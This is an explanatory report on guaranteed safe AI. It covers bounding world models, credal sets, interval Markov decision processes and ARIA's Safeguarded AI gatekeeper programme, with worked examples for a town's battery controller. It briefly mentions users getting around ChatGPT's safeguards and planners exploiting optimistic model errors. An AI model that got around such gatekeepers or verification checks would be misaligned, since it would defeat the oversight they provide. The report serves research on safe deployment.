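# World models that bound outcomes instead of predicting them

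## What is a world model that bounds outcomes, and why was it proposed?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only after somebody has shown, with an argument that others can check, that the risk of harm stays below an agreed limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several had been working on similar plans separately. One co-author, Ben Goldhaber, said in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI* that the paper grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they realised how similar their plans had become.

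The group was dissatisfied with testing. Developers mostly check an AI system by trying it on many inputs and asking people to provoke bad behaviour. This finds failures but puts no limit on the ones it misses. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months and whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release. They would like AI to follow civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

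A proof about the real world requires a mathematical description of it. That description can predict what will happen, or it can set limits on what could happen without predicting which of the possible outcomes will occur. This report covers the second kind.

### A battery for a town

Suppose a town gets its electricity through a line that carries at most 10 megawatts (MW). Demand goes above that for two hours every evening, and a large battery covers the difference. The battery stores 8 megawatt-hours (MWh) and delivers at most 4 MW. An AI controller charges it overnight and sells some of the energy during the day, when prices are good. If the controller sells too much, the town has a blackout. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

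The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. For the town, it consists of equations for how each command changes the battery's charge, along with a description of evening demand.

The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. It could be "no blackout" or, more realistically, a limit on probability, such as "on any evening, the chance of a blackout is below 1 in 10,000". Dalrymple and colleagues want the limit to be set through collective deliberation, since how much risk a town should accept is not a technical question.

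The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the controller's policy, its rule for choosing actions, meets the specification in the world model. Ideally it produces a formal proof, but the proposal also allows weaker results, such as an estimate that converges on the right answer as the computer does more work.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, described the three parts in The Cognitive Revolution interview as a gate. The AI system proposes an action or a policy, which is carried out only if the verifier finds that the chance of harm is below the threshold. The AI system can be a black box. The world model is separate from whatever the system's neural network learned about the town in training, and it sits outside the system, where people can read it and object to it. Ammann would add monitoring after deployment, with a more cautious backup controller taking over if real observations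 drift away from what the world model allows for.

### Predicting demand and bounding it

A predictive model gives one outcome, or one probability distribution, for each situation. If it predicts evening demand of 12 MW, the line falls short by 2 MW for two hours, and the town needs 4 MWh from the battery. A policy of always holding back 5 MWh passes the verifier with 1 MWh to spare. If demand then reaches 12.7 MW one evening, the town needs 5.4 MWh and the battery runs out. The verifier's proof was correct for the model, but the model underestimated the town's demand.

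A bounding model gives a set of outcomes or distributions that should contain the true one. The paper's term for this is conservative over-approximation. Here the model might put demand anywhere between 11 and 13 MW in each of the two hours, without saying which values are more likely. Researchers call a range of possibilities without probabilities nondeterminism, or Knightian uncertainty. The verifier must now check that the policy works for every combination in the range. The worst is 13 MW in both hours, which takes 6 MWh, so a policy that holds back 5 MWh fails and one that holds back 6 MWh passes. With the second policy, the town gets through the 12.7 MW evening.

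The range can also apply to a probability. Suppose engineers cannot rule out demand above 13 MW, but are confident that the chance of it on any evening is at most 1 in 20,000. A reserve of 6 MWh then meets the ceiling of 1 in 10,000, even though they don't know the exact chance.

### Sound, loose and vacuous

A bound is sound if the real system never exceeds it. A proof in a model with sound bounds also holds for the real system, because the verifier has already covered whatever the town does on a given evening. A failed proof does not show that the real system is unsafe. The policy of holding back 5 MWh failed because of an evening with 13 MW in both hours, which may never happen. If real demand never exceeds 12.4 MW, that policy is safe. An engineer whose policy is rejected learns only that this model cannot establish its safety, and may need a larger reserve or better evidence that justifies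 a narrower range.

This asymmetry makes crude models useful. The range of 11 to 13 MW leaves out the weather, the day of the week and what people are cooking, but the proof holds as long as demand stays within the range. A cold evening at 13.5 MW would take 7 MWh, so the guarantee for 6 MWh would not hold that night.

The obvious response is to widen the range, and it has a cost.

| Highest demand in the model | Reserve needed | Left for the controller to sell |
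|---|---|---|
| 12 MW (the prediction) | 4 MWh | 4 MWh |
| 13 MW | 6 MWh | 2 MWh |
| 14 MW | 8 MWh | nothing |
| 15 MW | 10 MWh | no policy passes |

A bound is tight when it is close to what can really happen and loose when it is far from it. If demand never exceeds 12.8 MW, the 14 MW bound is sound but so loose that the battery never earns any money. A 15 MW bound is vacuous, meaning too loose to prove anything useful. The line and battery together deliver at most 14 MW, so the verifier rejects every policy, even careful ones.

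Ammann gave a real example of this problem in her interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Someone who wants to screen newly designed molecules for toxicity can easily write a model that over-approximates what is unknown about the human body. The simplest version returns "uncertain, so do not synthesise it" for every query. She called that unsatisfying, and described the work as a push and pull between learning more about the body and being conservative about the rest.

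### What the 2024 paper requires

Under Definition 3.1 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them conservatively "if feasible". A developer who finds over-approximation infeasible can therefore use an ordinary forecast and still meet the definition.

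Appendix B has the formal version. Let $S$ be the states that the world can be in, $A$ the actions available to the system and $O$ the observations it can receive, and let $\Delta(X)$ stand for the probability distributions over $X$. A predictive model is then a function

$$m : S \times A \to \Delta(O \times S)$$

which takes the present state and an action and returns one distribution over what the system observes next and which state follows. The paper's general definition is

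$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ means that the function returns a set of such distributions. For the battery, the state would include the charge and the hour, and the action would be the amount of power sold. A predictive model is the special case in which the set has one member. A footnote gives the credal set, a convex set of distributions any of which may be the true one, as an example of the wider kind.

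The safety specification becomes a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For instance, the number could be the highest chance of a blackout under any distribution in the set. The verifier computes or estimates that number and may return a range of values. A system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permissible region.

The authors also rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if somebody managed to build it:

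- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans wrote, such as those in the scientific literature.
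- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, which human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models that somebody has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: again no world model, but now because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Most levels of this ranking allow a model either to bound outcomes or to predict them. An audited model at Level 3, for example, can return a single distribution or a set of them. Level 4 is the first level whose definition requires containment, because a sound abstraction is a simpler model whose possible behaviours include all those of the detailed one. Level 5 is the extreme case of bounding, a model that excludes nothing, so nobody could use it to prove anything about blackouts. An engineer could still prove that the controller's software never sends a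 sell command while its gauge reads below 6 MWh, because that claim concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with rigorous models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for anything social.

The paper is ambivalent about prediction. It says in a footnote that a world model's predictions need not be precise, and it suggests modelling people by listing what they might do, without probabilities. Yet where it discusses having language models write the world model, it names high predictive accuracy as a main challenge. It also answers the objection that the world is too complex to model partly by arguing that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That reply seems weak, because a system that carries out one harmful plan needs an accurate picture of only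 one route, while a verifier has to cover all of them. The paper's other reply, which is to include the uncertainty in the model and accept a weaker guarantee, is better and is the one that relies on bounding.

### Why a single distribution seemed too much to claim

Nobody can predict a town, an economy or an ecosystem exactly, so forecasters usually give probabilities. The case for bounding outcomes starts from the observation that a single probability distribution is itself a very detailed claim.

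In the battery example, suppose a bell curve centred on 12 MW, with a standard deviation of 0.3 MW, fits five years of evening records. Under that curve, the chance of demand above 13.5 MW is about 1 in 3.5 million. A second model is identical except that, on one evening in 2,000, a cold snap adds 1.5 MW. There is a 40% chance that five years pass without a cold snap, in which case the records give no evidence of the difference between the models. But under the second model, the chance of demand above 13.5 MW is about 1 in 4,000. A policy that holds back 7 MWh, enough for 13.5 MW, easily meets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 under the first model but breaks it under the second. Choosing only the bell curve therefore assumes something the data do not settle. A bounding model keeps both curves in the set and requires the policy to meet the ceiling under the worse one.

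The idea of proving things about a whole class of distributions reached this field through the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, who later co-wrote the 2024 paper. Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) covers machine-learned models in general. Traditional verification shows that a program $M$ has a property $P$ in an environment $E$, typically for all inputs. For a machine-learned model, Wing adds $D$, a description of the data the model will receive, so the task becomes $D, M \models P$. She proposes that "for all" should range over data distributions, but only those that real phenomena produce, because a model doesn't have to work for any others. This leaves open how to specify that class of distributions.

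Wing recognized that it is hard to describe data nobody has seen. Any description is an assumption, possibly the same one used to build the model. She proposed checking the description separately with statistical tools, or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Later work on bounding builds on the idea and has the same difficulty, and researchers still disagree about whether defining the class takes less scientific judgment than making a forecast.

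The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, extended the idea from data to the world. *Safeguarded AI*, its call for theory proposals dated 11 April 2024, gives the motive that probabilistic uncertainty alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". The call credits Wing and asks for system descriptions that define classes of probabilistic models. It defines correctness to mean that, for every model in the class, the probability of harm from deployment stays within a limit set by society. It also names credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism. ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year of this theory work.

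The call was based on a programme thesis by the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, who was also the lead author of the 2024 paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks what an autonomous agent would do to the world and keeps the agent within agreed limits. The mathematical models behind it would serve as "ground truth" about the bounds of what might occur, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit them. He listed several possible applications, including real-time dispatch of power on grids with energy storage, which resembles the town's battery example on a larger scale.

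For early applications, he wanted phenomena that scientists already understand in outline and that are "predictable in principle", so that small differences in starting conditions do not lead to very different outcomes. Bounds work best where forecasts are already decent, because there the range can be both sound and narrow. He did not propose starting with the harder domains, where no forecast is any good and a bound would be most useful.

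### ARIA's programme since 2024

The programme began in mid-2024 with three technical areas: a common language and proof checker, machine learning, and applications. ARIA planned a single £18m grant for the machine-learning area, with Bengio as scientific director alongside Dalrymple, but it will not award the grant. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA explained that general AI systems had improved faster than it expected. It no longer saw much point in training specialised systems to use its tools, and preferred to make the tools broader.

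Dalrymple has since become technical advisor, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, is director. Her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18m into tooling. It also gives a second reason for the change of course, that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now emphasises making society more resilient, with fleets of AI agents producing formally verified software and other artefacts.

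ARIA also changed which applications it funds. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, which gives a total budget of £59m, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems (software that controls physical processes, as in the battery example). The original aim of this work was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than open access through a chat interface. It assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers falsified by recent progress. The agency is instead backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m. The first-round projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end.

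Bounding models remain part of the programme's theory. Ammann still wants a modelling framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she lists the move from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models among the frontiers the programme should push. But the programme's first demonstrations will provide little evidence of how well bounding works for demand, weather or people. Most of what a cryptographic library or an operating-system kernel must handle can be written down exactly, so these demonstrations mainly test whether AI systems can produce proofs at scale. Energy dispatch remains on her list of possible later domains. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and she leaves open whether it will make another call for applications before then.

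## How are ranges of possibility written down and calculated with?

Dalrymple and colleagues' general definition lets a world model return any set of probability distributions. Nobody can calculate with arbitrary sets, so modellers use only sets with some regular shape. The shape determines which facts about the town the model can represent and how much work the verifier has to do.

### From one interval to a credal set

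The simplest way to write a range is as an interval, such as evening demand of 11 to 13 MW. The verifier calculates with the interval's two ends, as it did for the town's battery. Separate intervals cannot record a link between quantities. Suppose the engineers know that the town never uses more than 25 MWh over the two hours, because people who cook early don't cook late. An interval for each hour still allows 13 MW in both, or 26 MWh in total. The line supplies 20 MWh, so the verifier requires a 6 MWh reserve when 5 MWh would be enough.

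A set of possible next states can record that link by including only the pairs of hourly demands that can occur. The set can also contain outcomes that aren't numbers: by tomorrow the battery may be working, may have lost a module or may have failed completely. But this kind of nondeterminism cannot express that an outcome is rare. If even one listed outcome, such as complete battery failure, leads to a blackout, the highest blackout probability that fits the list is 1, however unlikely that outcome is. An engineer who has to prove that the probability is at most 1 in 10,000 can't do so with complete failure on the list, and removing it makes the model unsound.

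Putting an interval on the probability of each outcome solves this, because complete failure can stay in the model with a probability between 0 and, say, 0.0001. But separate intervals still cannot express a link between probabilities. Suppose a line fault and a battery fault are equally likely, and each has a probability between 0 and 0.5. The two intervals also allow a line fault with probability 0.5 and a battery fault with probability 0.

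A credal set can include links between probabilities, since any linear constraint on them defines a convex set of distributions. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates credal sets with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on either of the other colours. No single distribution justifies this, because green and blue together have probability 2/3, so at least one of them must be at least as likely as red. The credal set for the urn contains every distribution that gives red exactly 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between green and blue.

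For an event $E$ and a credal set $C$, the lower and upper probabilities are

$$\underline{P}(E) = \min_{P \in C} P(E), \qquad \overline{P}(E) = \max_{P \in C} P(E).$$

The classical source on lower and upper probabilities is the statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Walley interpreted them as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if an event $E$ happens. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. They would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Someone with a single distribution in mind has the same price for buying and selling.

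When two events cannot both happen, the upper probability that one or the other happens can be less than the sum of their upper probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, green and blue each have an upper probability of 2/3, but "green or blue" also has an upper probability of 2/3, because the two colours cannot both be at their maximum. An engineer who bounds the probabilities of two hazards separately and adds the results gets a valid upper bound on the probability of either occurring, but it may be twice as high as necessary.

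A credal set doesn't show which of its members are more plausible, so a far-fetched distribution at the edge counts as much as one in the middle. It must also be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Engineers who think that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6 have to include 0.5 as well. Adding these mixtures doesn't change the maximum probability of any one event, because that maximum always occurs at one of the set's corners.

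### Finding the worst case step by step

A battery controller makes many decisions in a row, so the verifier needs a model of how the town changes over time. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and a number $P(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An interval MDP replaces each of these numbers with a lower bound $\check{P}(s,a,s')$ and an upper bound $\hat{P}(s,a,s')$. The true probabilities may be any that lie between the bounds and add up to 1 for each state and action. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), which describes software for solving such models, credits the idea to Givan and colleagues in 2000.

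Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey this model and its relatives. They describe the calculation as a game. The controller picks an action, and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the probabilities, within the intervals, that are worst for the controller. Their version concerns rewards, which nature tries to make small. For harm, nature tries to make the probability large. Let $H_n(s)$ be the upper probability of harm within $n$ steps, starting from state $s$, when the controller acts as well as it can. In a state where the harm has already happened, $H_n$ is always 1. In every other state $H_0$ is 0, and

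$$H_{n+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A} \; \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s' \in S} p(s')\, H_n(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that fit the intervals. To check a given policy instead of searching for the best one, the verifier drops the minimum and uses whatever action the policy chooses.

The maximum inside the formula looks like the hard part, since $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ usually contains infinitely many distributions. A short greedy procedure finds it:

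1. Give every next state its lower bound.
2. Subtract the total from 1. The remainder is the budget, the probability still to be assigned.
3. Sort the next states by later risk, highest first.
4. Raise each in turn to its upper bound until the budget runs out.

No other allocation is worse for the controller, because moving probability from a state with lower later risk to one with higher later risk always increases the sum, and the procedure has already moved as much as the intervals allow.

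Suppose that after one evening the town's supply may be safe, degraded (the battery has lost a module) or harmed (there has been a blackout). The later risk, meaning the chance of a blackout by the end of the week, is 0 from the safe state, 0.1 from the degraded state and 1 from the harmed state. These numbers are again invented.

| Next state | Interval | Later risk | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
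| Safe | 0.90–0.98 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Degraded | 0.01–0.08 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Harmed | 0–0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Probability of harm | | | 0.028 | 0.002 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.91, which leaves 0.09 to distribute. For the worst case, the verifier adds 0.02 to the harmed state first, then adds the remaining 0.07 to the degraded state, bringing it to 0.08. The safe state stays at 0.90. The worst case is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.028. For the best case, the verifier sorts the states in the opposite order. It adds 0.08 to the safe state and the last 0.01 to the degraded state, bringing the degraded state to 0.02, so the best case is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

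A predictive model might set the three probabilities at 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, all inside the intervals, and calculate a risk of 0.014. With a limit of 0.02, the verifier would accept the action using the predictive model and reject it using the bounding model. If it accepts the action, the upper probability becomes the later risk in the calculation for the states one step earlier. The gap between the worst and best case usually grows as this is repeated over many steps.

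Modellers can also define the set by limiting the error across the whole distribution, which gives what Suilen and colleagues call an $L_1$-MDP. The modeller gives a central estimate and a number $d$, and the absolute differences from the estimate may add up to at most $d$. With the estimate above and $d = 0.04$, nature moves 0.02 of probability from safe to harmed, and the risk becomes 0.03 + 0.004 = 0.034. Which form suits a problem depends on how the modeller estimated the probabilities.

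### Two traps in the recursion

The interval for the harmed state starts at zero, but under the definition in Suilen and colleagues' survey, a transition either has a lower bound above zero or does not exist. The restriction is there because of problems with no time limit, where the usual algorithms first sort the states by whether a policy can be certain of reaching the target. If a transition may or may not exist, it is unclear how to sort them. The survey points to methods from statistical model checking that avoid the restriction, and the recursion works without it over a fixed number of steps. Safety models need intervals that start at zero, since an engineer can rarely show that a disaster has more than zero probability.

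A verifier can also get a wrong answer by stopping too early. If the specification covers the whole future of the system, the verifier has to run the recursion until the values settle. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that for ordinary MDPs the standard method approaches the answer only from below. For example, each step in some state might bring a 1% chance of a blackout, a 1% chance that an upgrade ends the danger for good, and a 98% chance of no change. The long-run probability of a blackout is then 0.5. A program that stops once a step changes the result by less than 0.001 stops after about 115 steps and reports 0.45. That figure is not a valid upper bound, even though every individual calculation was correct.

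Hartmanns and Kaminski use the lower value to guess an upper one and then prove the guess correct. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a different algorithm for interval MDPs. It starts every undecided state with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, then updates both, using the worst-case probabilities for each separately. A user who stops the algorithm early still has a reliable upper value.

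Software for these calculations is mature. The model checkers PRISM and Storm, which verify probabilistic models automatically, both include the worst-case recursion. Engineers also use this recursion for systems whose states vary continuously. For example, *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) replaces such a system with an interval MDP that has finitely many states.

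### Whether the unknown may change

The inner maximum is taken separately for each state and action, so nature's choice for one pair doesn't limit its choice for any other. Researchers call a model with this property rectangular, and every interval MDP has it.

A coin example illustrates the drawback of the assumption. The coin's probability of heads, or bias, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and somebody tosses it twice. How likely are the two results to differ?

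| Assumption about the bias | Probability that the tosses differ |
|---|---|
| The same for both tosses | 0.48–0.50 |
| May change between tosses, whatever the first result | 0.48–0.52 |
| May change in response to the first result | 0.40–0.60 |

If a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and stays fixed, the probability that two tosses land differently is $2\theta(1-\theta)$. This is 0.50 for a fair coin and 0.48 at both ends of the range. If $\theta$ can change between tosses, it may be 0.4 for the first and 0.6 for the second, and the probability becomes 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52.

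An interval MDP gives the widest range. To tell whether the tosses differ, the model has to record the first result, so it needs one state for "after heads" and another for "after tails", each with its own interval. The model therefore allows a bias of 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails, even though a real coin's bias doesn't depend on the previous toss. With those biases, the second toss differs from the first with probability 0.6 in either case.

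Rectangular sets ignore links between unknowns. This only adds possibilities, so the resulting bounds are always sound, though they can be looser. Modellers accept the looseness because keeping the links makes the bounds hard to compute. Suilen and colleagues report results by Wiesemann and colleagues for evaluating a policy when later rewards count for less. If the set of transition probabilities is convex and rectangular, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Without rectangularity the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

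A compromise is to let unknowns be linked across the actions available in one state but not across states. This remains tractable for convex sets, but the result depends on whether nature sees the controller's action before choosing the unknown values. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions that share one unknown, between 0.1 and 0.9. One action does badly when the unknown is high and the other when it is low. If nature sees the action, it can limit the controller's expected reward to 55. If it doesn't, its best choice is 0.5, and the controller's expected reward is 75.

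A separate question is whether nature must repeat its earlier choice when the process returns to the same state. For rectangular models with no time limit, Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that the worst-case value is the same either way, provided the controller and nature both choose without regard to history. The future looks the same on every visit, so the worst choice doesn't change. This doesn't help with the coin, because "after heads" and "after tails" are different states.

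How much the assumption matters depends on what the unknown is. A manufacturing defect in the battery stays the same from one evening to the next, and a model that lets it come and go will overstate some risks. The weather can change every evening, and so can the actions of a person trying to cause a blackout, who may well respond to what has just happened. For an unknown that stays fixed, a modeller can use a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite list of complete models, one of which is true throughout. A good policy for it generally needs memory, since past evenings give evidence about which model is true. Such a policy is also much harder to compute. Suilen and colleagues report that with an arbitrary number of environments, even deciding whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be at least as hard as NP-hard problems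 like the one above.

### Connecting models of separate parts

Different teams would model a power grid's line, battery and demand separately, then connect the models. ARIA listed three kinds of connection that its modelling language should support: switching between regimes, running systems side by side with a shared boundary, and feeding the output of one system into another. Each is well understood for ordinary probability, but with credal sets, connecting the parts can lose information about which unknowns they share.

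Suppose a fair coin decides whether the line or the battery comes under strain on a given evening. The strained part fails only if its installer did bad work, and nobody knows how good the installers are. If one person installed both parts, there are two extreme cases: no fault at all, or a 50% chance each of a line fault and a battery fault. If two people did the work, there are two more cases, in which only one of the parts is bad, so the credal set is larger.

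The chance of a line fault lies between 0 and 0.5 under both assumptions, so a specification about the line alone would not distinguish them. But if the line's owner pays the battery's owner £10,000 for a line fault and receives the same sum for a battery fault, the expected net payment is zero with one installer and can be anything from −£5,000 to £5,000 with two.

If one team models the line and another models the battery, each with its own credal set, the usual rule for combining the sets allows every combination of their members. It therefore gives the answer for two installers even if there was only one. The order of the steps also matters. If the installer's quality comes before the coin in the calculation, it is the same for heads and tails. If it comes after, it can differ between them, as in the earlier example. In ordinary probability, independent steps can go in either order, so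 engineers can draw a system as boxes joined by wires and the drawing has one meaning. Under the usual rule for credal sets, the same drawing can have two meanings, depending on which step comes first.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, proved that this problem arises in any model that meets two requirements for a simple programming language with fair coins and unknown yes-or-no choices. First, the programmer should be able to swap independent steps and delete a step whose result the program never uses. Second, a step that appears on both sides of an if-statement should mean the same if the programmer moves it in front. People ordinarily reason about programs in both ways. Together, the requirements make it possible to turn the one-installer program into the two-installer program line by line, so the model must treat the two as equal. The problem occurs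 when the same unknown appears on both sides of the if-statement and nothing records that it is the same one.

Their solution is to give each unknown choice a name. Two choices with the same name are the same unknown, and choices with different names are unrelated. A program that uses a set of names $A$ then becomes a function

$$2^A \to \Delta(X),$$

which takes a yes-or-no answer for every name and returns one ordinary distribution over the outcomes $X$. The program becomes a credal set only at the end, when the calculation ranges over all the answers and their mixtures. Until then the links remain in place.

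Liell-Cock and Staton proved two main theorems about this system. First, connecting programs by name always gives a credal set contained in the one from the usual rule, so the bounds are at least as tight. Second, the system makes no redundant distinctions between programs, because treating any more of them as equal would mean either treating different credal sets as the same or giving up one of the two requirements. The results cover finite sets of outcomes and programs without open-ended loops.

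### What the newer work adds

In 2026 the same pair turned the theory into a working language called IMP. Like existing languages for ordinary probability, it translates each program into a compact diagram of yes-or-no variables. It fixes the weights of coins with known odds and leaves the weights of unknown choices open. If a programmer uses one name twice along the same path, the compiler reports an error, because the repeated name could mean either the same draw or a new one.

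In one example, a robot crosses a road in two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. If each move's success probability is a separate variable, the probability that the robot ends up in the middle of the road is at most 0.48. The example is presented as an interval MDP, but a standard interval MDP also allows a different success probability for each position, which raises the maximum to 0.60. The 0.48 limit assumes that the second move's success probability doesn't depend on how the first move went.

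Names don't fully solve the problem of the fixed coin. IMP represents the range from 0.4 to 0.6 as an unknown choice between the two ends. If the programmer makes that choice once and uses it for both tosses, the calculated probability that they differ is exactly 0.48, because both ends give 0.48. A fair coin gives 0.50, so this bound is unsound. Using separate names for the two tosses gives a range of 0.48 to 0.52, which is sound but loose. Adding more candidate biases between the ends would shrink the error but not remove it.

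Liell-Cock and Staton offer three ways to calculate bounds in IMP. Exact enumeration tries every combination of extreme answers, so the work doubles with each name. A gradient search is faster but may settle on a case that is not the worst. The reported upper probability is then lower than the true one, which is dangerous for a safety ceiling. On an enlarged version of Ellsberg's urn, their search stayed accurate up to nine colours. Interval arithmetic takes a single pass and is always sound, but it doesn't account for which unknowns are the same, or even that the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1. For a program with the same structure as the one-installer example, and scores of 10 and −10 for the two faults, it returns a range from −5 to 5 when the exact answer is 0.

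*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) describes a logic for programs in which an adversary writes all its choices on a tape before the program starts, so it cannot react to random results. This corresponds to the middle row of the coin table. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) uses diagrams of boxes and wires. The research had funding from ARIA's programme. The paper gives a complete list of equations for a version of Liell-Cock and Staton's system restricted to yes-or-no values, so any two diagrams with the same meaning can be turned into each other using the equations. It also adds conditioning, which means updating on an observation. Choices in this language have no names, which makes it less expressive.

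These methods are still far from modelling a power grid. ARIA wants the language to represent systems that include differential equations and physical processes that switch between modes, but the existing theory handles only finitely many outcomes. Scale is a problem even for small models. An IMP program can repeat a step a fixed number of times, so it could follow the town's battery for a week. With two unknowns per evening, exact enumeration needs 16,384 passes for seven evenings and about 10¹⁸ for thirty. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that calculating tight bounds is #P-hard in general, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem. The interval MDP recursion does the same small amount of work for every evening, but it allows the unknown probabilities to change from one evening to the next.

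## When does a safety proof about a wider model hold in the real system?

The calculations so far give the highest probability of harm that a model allows, but the town needs to know about its own battery. A short argument connects the model's bound to the real battery.

1. Fix the controller's policy. When the town runs it, events follow some true probability distribution $P^*$, which nobody knows.
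2. The world model gives a set $C$ of distributions for the same policy.
3. The verifier proves that every distribution in $C$ gives harm a probability of at most $c$.
4. Suppose that $P^*$ is a member of $C$.
5. Then $P^*$ gives harm a probability of at most $c$, because step 3 covered every member.

$$P^*(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \max_{P \in C} P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; c$$

Step 4 is a claim about the town, so no proof inside the model can establish it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about control software, where engineers must show that their model fits the real system as well as that they built it correctly. If $P^*$ lies outside $C$, the real risk may still be below $c$, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

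### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can compare years of the real system's behaviour with a set of distributions all at once, so modellers look for a condition on single steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give one in their definition of a sound abstraction, which starts with a relation linking each real state to the model states that may represent it. An engineer can get from a real state to a later model state either by letting the real system take a step and translating the result into the model, or by translating first and letting the model take a step. The abstraction is sound if the second route allows everything that the first can produce.

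Suppose the model records the battery's charge only in bands of 1 MWh. The real charge is 6.4 MWh, and over the next hour the battery delivers 1.5 MWh, which leaves 4.9 MWh, in the band from 4 to 5. The model records only that the charge began between 6 and 7 MWh, so the charge could end anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5, and a sound model allows both the band from 4 to 5 and the one from 5 to 6. A model that used the middle of the starting band would calculate 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 MWh and allow only the upper band, which excludes the real charge.

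If the condition holds for every step and the model covers the real starting state, the model also covers the real state after any number of steps. The model must also count a band as harmful if any real state in it is harmful. A band that includes an empty battery during the evening peak counts as a blackout, even though most charges in that band would keep the lights on for a while.

A safety proof also has to cover the system's starting state, which is easy to forget. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an engineer with a perfect model of physics still could not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that aren't contained in the laws of physics. ARIA's first programme thesis therefore calls for a guarantee that holds for every plausible initial condition. For the battery, the initial conditions would include its charge at noon and the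 health of each module.

### Which claims carry over

The argument works for claims about everything the model allows, but not for claims that the model allows some good outcome, because the real system may never produce that outcome. For example, the earlier calculation for one evening's action put the risk of a blackout by the end of the week between 0.002 and 0.028. This supports the claim that the town's risk is at most 0.028, but not that it is as low as 0.002.

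| Claim proved in a sound model | Does it hold for the town? |
|---|---|
| The risk is at most 0.028 under every allowed distribution | Yes |
| The risk is at least 0.002 under every allowed distribution | Yes |
| Some allowed distribution gives a risk of 0.002 | The town's own distribution may be a different one |
| The battery can recover from a fault by Friday | The town may never see the recovery |
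| The plan works if demand stays at 11 MW | Only if demand does stay at 11 MW |

What a calculation proves depends on how it resolves the unknowns. The recursion in the previous section used the worst probabilities the model allows. This is hostile resolution, and it gives an upper limit on harm. Helpful resolution instead uses the best probabilities for the controller. If demand can be anywhere between 11 and 13 MW, a reserve of 2 MWh passes under helpful resolution because it covers an evening at 11 MW. The calculation is correct, but it proves only that the policy works on at least one possible evening.

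The controller's choices are easy to confuse with nature's because a model of decisions needs both. The verifier may assume that the controller chooses its own actions well. Suppose an engineer lists "the neighbouring town sends 1 MW on request" as an action. The verifier will then rely on that power whenever it helps. If the neighbour can refuse, the request is the controller's choice, but the reply is nature's. A planner that searches hard will tend to find plans that depend on such mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models, that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

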